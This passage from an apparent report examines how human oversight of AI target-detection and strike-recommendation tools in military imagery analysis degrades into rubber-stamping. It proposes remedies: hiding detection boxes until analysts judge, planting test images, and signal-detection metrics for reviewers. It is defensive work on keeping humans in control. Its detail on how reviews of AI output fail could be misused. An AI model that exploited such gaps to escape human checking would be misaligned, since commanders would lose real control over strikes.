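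If she needs six seconds to open and examine an image, by the third year she will not have time to do it for every flag. She will probably open only the flags that look doubtful on the list and confirm the rest from the label and score. The procedure has not changed, and she still clicks on every detection. But for most flags her work is now approval, because she accepts or rejects a conclusion without seeing the evidence. No commander chose to move her to approval, and nobody tested whether she could do it well.

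The same thing can happen a stage earlier, when an analyst with too many images stops searching outside the boxes. Pierson describes Israel's use of automation under continuous threat with few analysts, and concludes that past a certain level of demand "automation stops being a choice". That may be true of a force at war, but a commander can still choose to add people, search a smaller area, raise the threshold and miss more launchers, or accept approval openly and test for it.

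NGA may be developing a process for making that choice. Rear Adm. Baker said in June 2026 that the agency wanted AI to help its executives compare demands with resources and express the gap as a risk, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. A shortage of analysts would then appear as a risk that someone has to accept, if the calculation includes the checks people no longer have time to make.

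Units can also use records they probably already keep to check whether a supervisor's review is becoming less careful. The software can log how long she spends on each flag and whether she opens the image. At the loose threshold, 999 of the 1,089 flags are false, so a supervisor who examines them should reject about 92 per cent. If her rejection rate falls to 60 per cent with the same software, threshold and terrain, either many more launchers have arrived or she has begun confirming flags without looking at them. A second analyst could find out which by opening 50 of the confirmed images.

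## Designing decision-support tools for real oversight

An audit like that can reveal that a supervisor has stopped examining images only after the fact. The design of her tool affects whether she stops, because it determines what she sees, in what order, and how much time she has. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over one's own state (which an exhausted person lacks), and the will to do the job properly. In their workshops, twelve people had 20 minutes to oversee a language model that had graded 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left under 15 seconds for each, and found this frustrating and ineffective.

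According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on AI oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies that use mostly artificial checking tasks and measure success indirectly. The best field evidence comes from airports and breast-screening clinics, so applying it to imagery analysis involves some guesswork.

### Judging before the boxes appear

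At the analysis stage, the tool can hide the software's detection boxes until the analyst has searched the image and recorded what she found. It then shows the boxes and lets her change her answer. The boxes can't direct her first search, and the unit has a record of what she thought without them.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared showing the software's marks with the image and showing them only after the viewer had given a first answer. Volunteers with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement, and a tenth of the images held a cancer. The volunteers missed 29 per cent of cancers when the marks appeared with the image and 21 per cent when they appeared after a first answer, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the software had marked the wrong place. Where it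 had marked nothing, the order made no clear difference. Where it had marked the cancer correctly, volunteers missed 11 per cent of cancers when they answered first and 6 per cent when they saw the marks with the image, perhaps because some stuck to their first answer. A military unit with very accurate software could therefore miss more launchers if it hid the marks until analysts had answered.

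People missed more cancers when the boxes were optional. When Kunar let them choose whether to see the boxes after answering, they looked at them on only 34 per cent of images. They missed 32 per cent of cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the boxes appeared automatically.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar arrangement in German breast-screening clinics. A radiologist reads the mammogram without the software's marks, and an alert appears only if the radiologist clears an image that the software rates highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study can't show exactly how many of those cancers they would otherwise have missed.

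The alerts add little time, but the unaided search takes as long as before. The method therefore suits images that analysts would search anyway, such as the weekly photograph of an important depot. It may also work only when people have something to look at, such as an image. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three designs meant to interrupt automatic acceptance failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

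### Searching the unmarked parts

A billion-pixel image fills about 270 screens of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels at full resolution. At ten seconds a screen, searching the whole image takes 45 minutes. An analyst who jumps between detection boxes may see only twenty screens and not realise how much she has skipped. The tool could shade the parts she has displayed at full resolution, let her switch off the boxes with one key, and put the coverage in her report, such as "searched 190 of 270 screens".

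People need the most help in the emptiest parts of an image. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, had people mark small solar panels in aerial images and found that they did worse where panels were scarce. Experience did not significantly help. The case for shading the areas an analyst has viewed is mostly an inference from results like this. An analyst can also finish the shading by scrolling quickly across the remaining screens.

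The tool should also keep the commander's question beside the image. Malek, Brett and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document* that an analyst asked only to report vehicles may write "tanks", while one asked about threats may recognise a column endangering a friendly unit. None of the 110 features they catalogued in four workstations of the time supported that kind of analysis.

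### Planting known images

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work by inserting pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice them. A unit could test its supervisors the same way with pictures of launchers. At about the airport rate of 3 per cent, the supervisor with 1,089 flags would see 33 extra tiles a night, which would take her five and a half minutes.

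Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes before a score reflects the screener and not the luck of getting easy ones. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

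*r*ₖ = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and the supervisor would reach 100 in three nights. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person, and 200 images should give 0.82 (1.4 ÷ 1.7).

Screeners with higher scores on planted images also caught more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to carry through airport checkpoints. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of planted launchers probably catches a smaller share of real ones. Scores also grew closer together as screeners improved, so Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90 per cent.

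Some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that removing the misaligned images would raise the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. A launcher pasted into a satellite photograph could have a shadow pointing the wrong way or no tracks in the snow behind it. A unit can avoid such flaws by photographing its own vehicles under netting.

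What a unit learns from planted test images depends on where it adds them. Images of launchers added to the supervisor's queue test only the supervisor. If the unit instead adds 100 to the raw imagery, the detector might flag 90 and the supervisor might confirm 81 of those, so together they would catch 81 per cent. The unit should also plant images of crane lorries and empty fields, because otherwise a supervisor could score perfectly by confirming everything.

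The serious danger is that a planted launcher reaches a commander's map. At airports, the system tells screeners that a projected item is fake as soon as they report it, and they then examine the bag again without it. A military tool would have to remove each planted detection as soon as the supervisor gives any answer, and before anything leaves her screen.

### Cleared tiles and crowded screens

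Planted images test the software only on the kinds of launcher that people chose to plant. To find others, the tool can also show analysts some tiles that the software cleared, for example 25 chosen at random and 25 that scored just below the threshold. At the strict threshold, the 25 near-threshold tiles would include a launcher about every other night.

The supervisor should not know which tiles the software cleared. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on untagged ones. The tagged images were probably easier, but the tag may also have encouraged haste, and radiologists still found 20 cancers among them. A missing box would reveal that the software had cleared a tile, so the tool could also remove the boxes from a tenth of the flagged tiles. If a tile without a box takes 15 seconds to review instead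 of ten, the whole arrangement adds about 22 minutes a night.

A second reader is not enough on its own. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that settling disagreements between software and people can't correct errors that both make. If camouflage netting fools both the detector and the analyst, there is no disagreement to settle.

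With live video, the supervisor also needs a limit on the number of feeds. Suppose she watches four, looking at each for 10 seconds in turn, and a launcher crosses one of them in 20 seconds. Even if she recognises every launcher she glimpses, her chance of spotting this one is (20 + 10) ÷ 40, or 75 per cent. With eight feeds, it falls to 38 per cent.

*Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* (Mobility Engineering, 2022) reports that the US Air Force's research laboratory wants analysts to handle several feeds at once and expects this to add workload and fatigue. It proposes software that shifts tasks between people and machines as the load changes. But in the earlier *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (2013), Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems, concluded that the displays then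 in use did not meet their needs, and noted that giving one operator several Predator drones had met with limited success.

The length of the watch also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which busy screeners missed more planted images after ten minutes. EU rules limit a screener to 20 minutes at the X-ray screen, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how performance changes over time. Under the same rule, three hours of reviewing flags would take nine turns, and the unit would need other people or other work to fill the time between them.

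### What an approver needs to see

AI recommendations can change how people judge evidence even when their accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy was similar with and without AI help, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Expertise did not prevent this effect. People whose tool helped them weigh hypotheses required about as much evidence as people with no AI.

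An approval screen should show the evidence for each plausible explanation of a detected object (launcher, crane lorry, decoy) beside the recommended action. It should include the source image and any evidence against the recommendation, such as an earlier photograph or an analyst's objection. This adds reading time, and somebody has to find the contrary evidence. If the evidence comes only from the detector's output, the screen will leave out whatever the detector missed.

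The tool should also show which sensor took the image, when, and who has altered the file since, because even a trained approver who sees only the picture could be looking at a fake. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts correctly told real images from AI-generated ones 72 per cent of the time, and about 82 per cent after half an hour of training.

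It may help to show whether an earlier judgement came from software or a person, as NGA's machine-generated label partly does. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than a wrong one from a colleague. They also dismissed a few correct AI findings, and overall accuracy was lower when AI read first. In Sánchez's review, wrong advice misled doctors equally whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a person, so labels are easy to add but not a dependable safeguard.

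Refusing a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If acceptance takes one click and refusal takes a typed justification, an officer in doubt has a reason to accept. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites research that treats over-reliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting. A tool can change that balance by requiring the same number of clicks for both answers, adding a "look again" button, and letting a recommendation lapse if nobody responds. Officers will then probably refuse some good recommendations, and each new look uses scarce sensor time.

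Interface design cannot make up for a commander who ranks officers by decisions per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore requires that overriding the software not harm an officer's career. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) traces automation bias partly to organisation and motivation, which the software's supplier does not control. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, but the division of labour in the military is similar, since a contractor designs the interface and the unit sets the quotas.

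Recommendations should arrive no faster than people can check them. If it takes 90 seconds to read the evidence and open the images, one officer can check 40 recommendations an hour. When the software produces 100 an hour, the tool should pass on the 40 most important and list the other 60 as unreviewed. Forcing a delay before the "accept" button works is a poor substitute, because slowing people down did not help them find rare targets in Wolfe's search experiments.

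### Scores, dates and explanations

Officers may mistake the score in a box labelled "launcher, 83%" for the probability that the object is a launcher. A better display would show how often similar detections have been correct, such as "21 of 60 detections with similar scores in snow were launchers", or state that "no detections in snow have been checked". Showing the number correct and the number checked lets an officer see that 2 out of 5 is weaker evidence than 24 out of 60, though both are 40%. To maintain this record, the unit has to keep confirming what its detections really were, which is slow and sometimes impossible.

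Experiments give some support to displaying a model's confidence. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one in which a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model's house-price estimates. But people also anchor on a displayed score, so an analyst should see it only after recording a judgement. The wording of the software's recommendation also matters. In *The message matters*, changing it affected how well people detected rare cancers, and in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people did better when told that the software could fail.

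A tired officer can easily overlook the age of an image or miss its significance, even when the tool displays a timestamp. The tool could convert that age into the distance a target might have travelled. If an image is six hours old, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 240 kilometres away by road.

*AI Watchdog* reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and that in five studies with 731 people they reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. For example, an officer can check an outline around a crane's folded arm in seconds if last week's photograph is beside it, but has to redo the analysis or take it on trust if the explanation is a paragraph about "a posture consistent with launch preparation". Every statement in an explanation should therefore link to the part of the image or report that supports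 it.

A tool can also prompt the officer to examine the assumptions behind a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with people using AI to help with writing, and it reduced over-reliance without adding mental effort. But participants rated a different exercise, based on what-if questions, as more helpful. A unit that chose its interface based on officers' preferences could therefore pick the less effective one.

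### One lorry, two tools

Suppose a satellite photographs a building site after the first snowfall. The detector marks a crane lorry as a launcher with a score of 0.83, and 14 hours later a planning system recommends a strike.

In a poorly designed tool, the supervisor sees a box already labelled "launcher" and a counter showing 400 flags still to check, and she confirms the label in three seconds. The watch officer then sees a red dot, "83%", and a fluent paragraph describing a long vehicle with a raised tube. The "approve" button is green, while "reject" opens a form with five required fields. The officer approves after six seconds, and the log records a name, a time and the word "approved".

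In the better tool, some flagged tiles reach the supervisor without a box marking the detection, and the lorry is in one of them. The tool shows the software's label only after she has written her own, "crane?". Because the two disagree, the tool fetches last week's photograph, which shows the same vehicle lifting roof beams. She rejects the detection, and her decision is final.

If the analyst wrongly confirms a detection, the officer still sees the photograph, its age, the picture with the roof beams and a note that nobody has checked this detector in snow. The officer can refuse with one click or ask for a new image. Reading all this takes about 90 seconds.

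The better tool can still miss a real launcher. If one is under netting on the other side of the site and the detector gives it a very low score, it never enters the queue. Only the random sample or another source of intelligence would lead anyone to look there.

### What to record and measure

A reviewer should be able to replay what the person saw. For each decision, the log needs at least:

- the image, its capture time, and the versions of the model and threshold in use
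- every box, score, explanation and earlier image on the screen, and when each appeared
- the area displayed, the zoom level, and how long the person kept it open
- the person's first judgement, final judgement and reason for any change

Zoom matters because a reviewer can have an image open without being able to make out the objects in it. At 30 centimetres a pixel, a launcher 12 metres long covers 40 pixels. If the reviewer shrinks a square billion-pixel image to fit the screen, the launcher covers fewer than two. A log that recorded only that the image was open for 60 seconds would make this look like a careful check.

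Eye trackers could show where the person looked, but they are not yet dependable enough for routine use. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used them on three radiologists reading chest X-rays. For one radiologist, they got usable data on only 74 of 96 images in one session. The radiologists looked at more of the lungs when boxes were present, whereas an earlier mammography study found that readers looked at less of the breast. All three saw the boxed images first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Tracking people's eyes all night is also intrusive, and analysts who feel watched may look at things only so that the tracker records it.

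Commanders may be tempted to use the override rate, the share of recommendations that people refuse, as a measure of oversight. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and two officers each refuse 20:

| | Careful officer | Officer who refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused | 18 of 20 | about 0.4 of 20 |
| Right recommendations refused | 2 of 980 | about 19.6 of 980 |
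| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

The rate at which an officer rejects recommendations is informative only if the unit knows roughly how many recommendations are wrong, as it does for the flags at the loose threshold. Otherwise, a rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the officer approves everything, and a high rate could mean that the officer is vigilant or distrusts good advice.

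Planted errors provide that knowledge. Suppose a unit plants 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations among an officer's work. Officer A accepts 80 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Officer B accepts 90 and 20. Both are correct 85 per cent of the time, but B lets through twice as many errors. Signal detection theory, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* uses, separates the ability to tell right from wrong (*d′*) from the amount of evidence a person demands (*c*):

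*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of right recommendations accepted, *F* is the share of wrong ones accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Both officers have a *d′* of 2.12, so B can tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as A can. But *c* is +0.22 for A and −0.22 for B, which means B accepts recommendations on less evidence. A tool that shows the evidence against a recommendation first might help B more than another course in recognising launchers.

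Units should repeat these tests, because people's behaviour changes after a tool is introduced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug trials, treats human review as a control that needs its own tests of timing, effectiveness and failure.

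### Defence guidance

British and NATO documents support much of this in principle. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's defence laboratory, lists six dimensions of human control from NATO research: free choice among the options, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal human control", in which a person satisfies a policy but lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the result. The watch officer with the dot falls short on at least time and both kinds of understanding.

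The dimensions are matters of degree, so a unit has to set its own figures for them, such as 90 seconds per recommendation or a catch rate of 85 per cent on planted errors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) bases compliance on how a system does its job rather than what the job is. It asks for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" and requires staff working with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced. Its cover note describes many of the requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because the supporting tools are still in development.

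In the United States, the Pentagon's 2024 test manual requires testers to evaluate people and software together. A programme could meet part of that requirement by using planted errors. The January 2026 strategy works against this because it rewards fast deployment, and a planted-image system takes time to build.

### When checking costs lives

Officers under attack may reasonably object that every extra click gives a launcher time to fire or drive away. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 95 are on real launchers and five are on lorries mistaken for launchers. A 90-second check of each recommendation catches four of the five errors. If half of all launchers leave within 30 minutes, about three of the 95 escape during the checks. If half leave within five minutes, about 18 escape. The check looks worthwhile in the first case. In the second, its value depends on what those 18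 launchers would hit and who is near the four lorries that would otherwise be struck.

The delay also matters less when the imagery is already old. If a satellite image takes an hour to reach the ground station, the check adds 2.5 per cent to the wait, and speeding up the download would save more time than skipping the review. The delay matters more for live drone video, where the officer may have only a minute. Units can prepare for those cases by checking vehicles before a decision about them becomes urgent, so that the officer only has to confirm that the launcher on the screen is the one an analyst identified that morning.

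Some threats, such as a missile seconds from a ship, leave no time for a person to check the system's decision. Boardman and McNeish accept that people then have to exercise control in advance, by limiting where, when and against what the system may act and by setting the conditions under which it must stop. Such limits make sense against incoming missiles, because few other things look or move like them. They protect people much less when the target is a long vehicle in the snow that could be a crane lorry.
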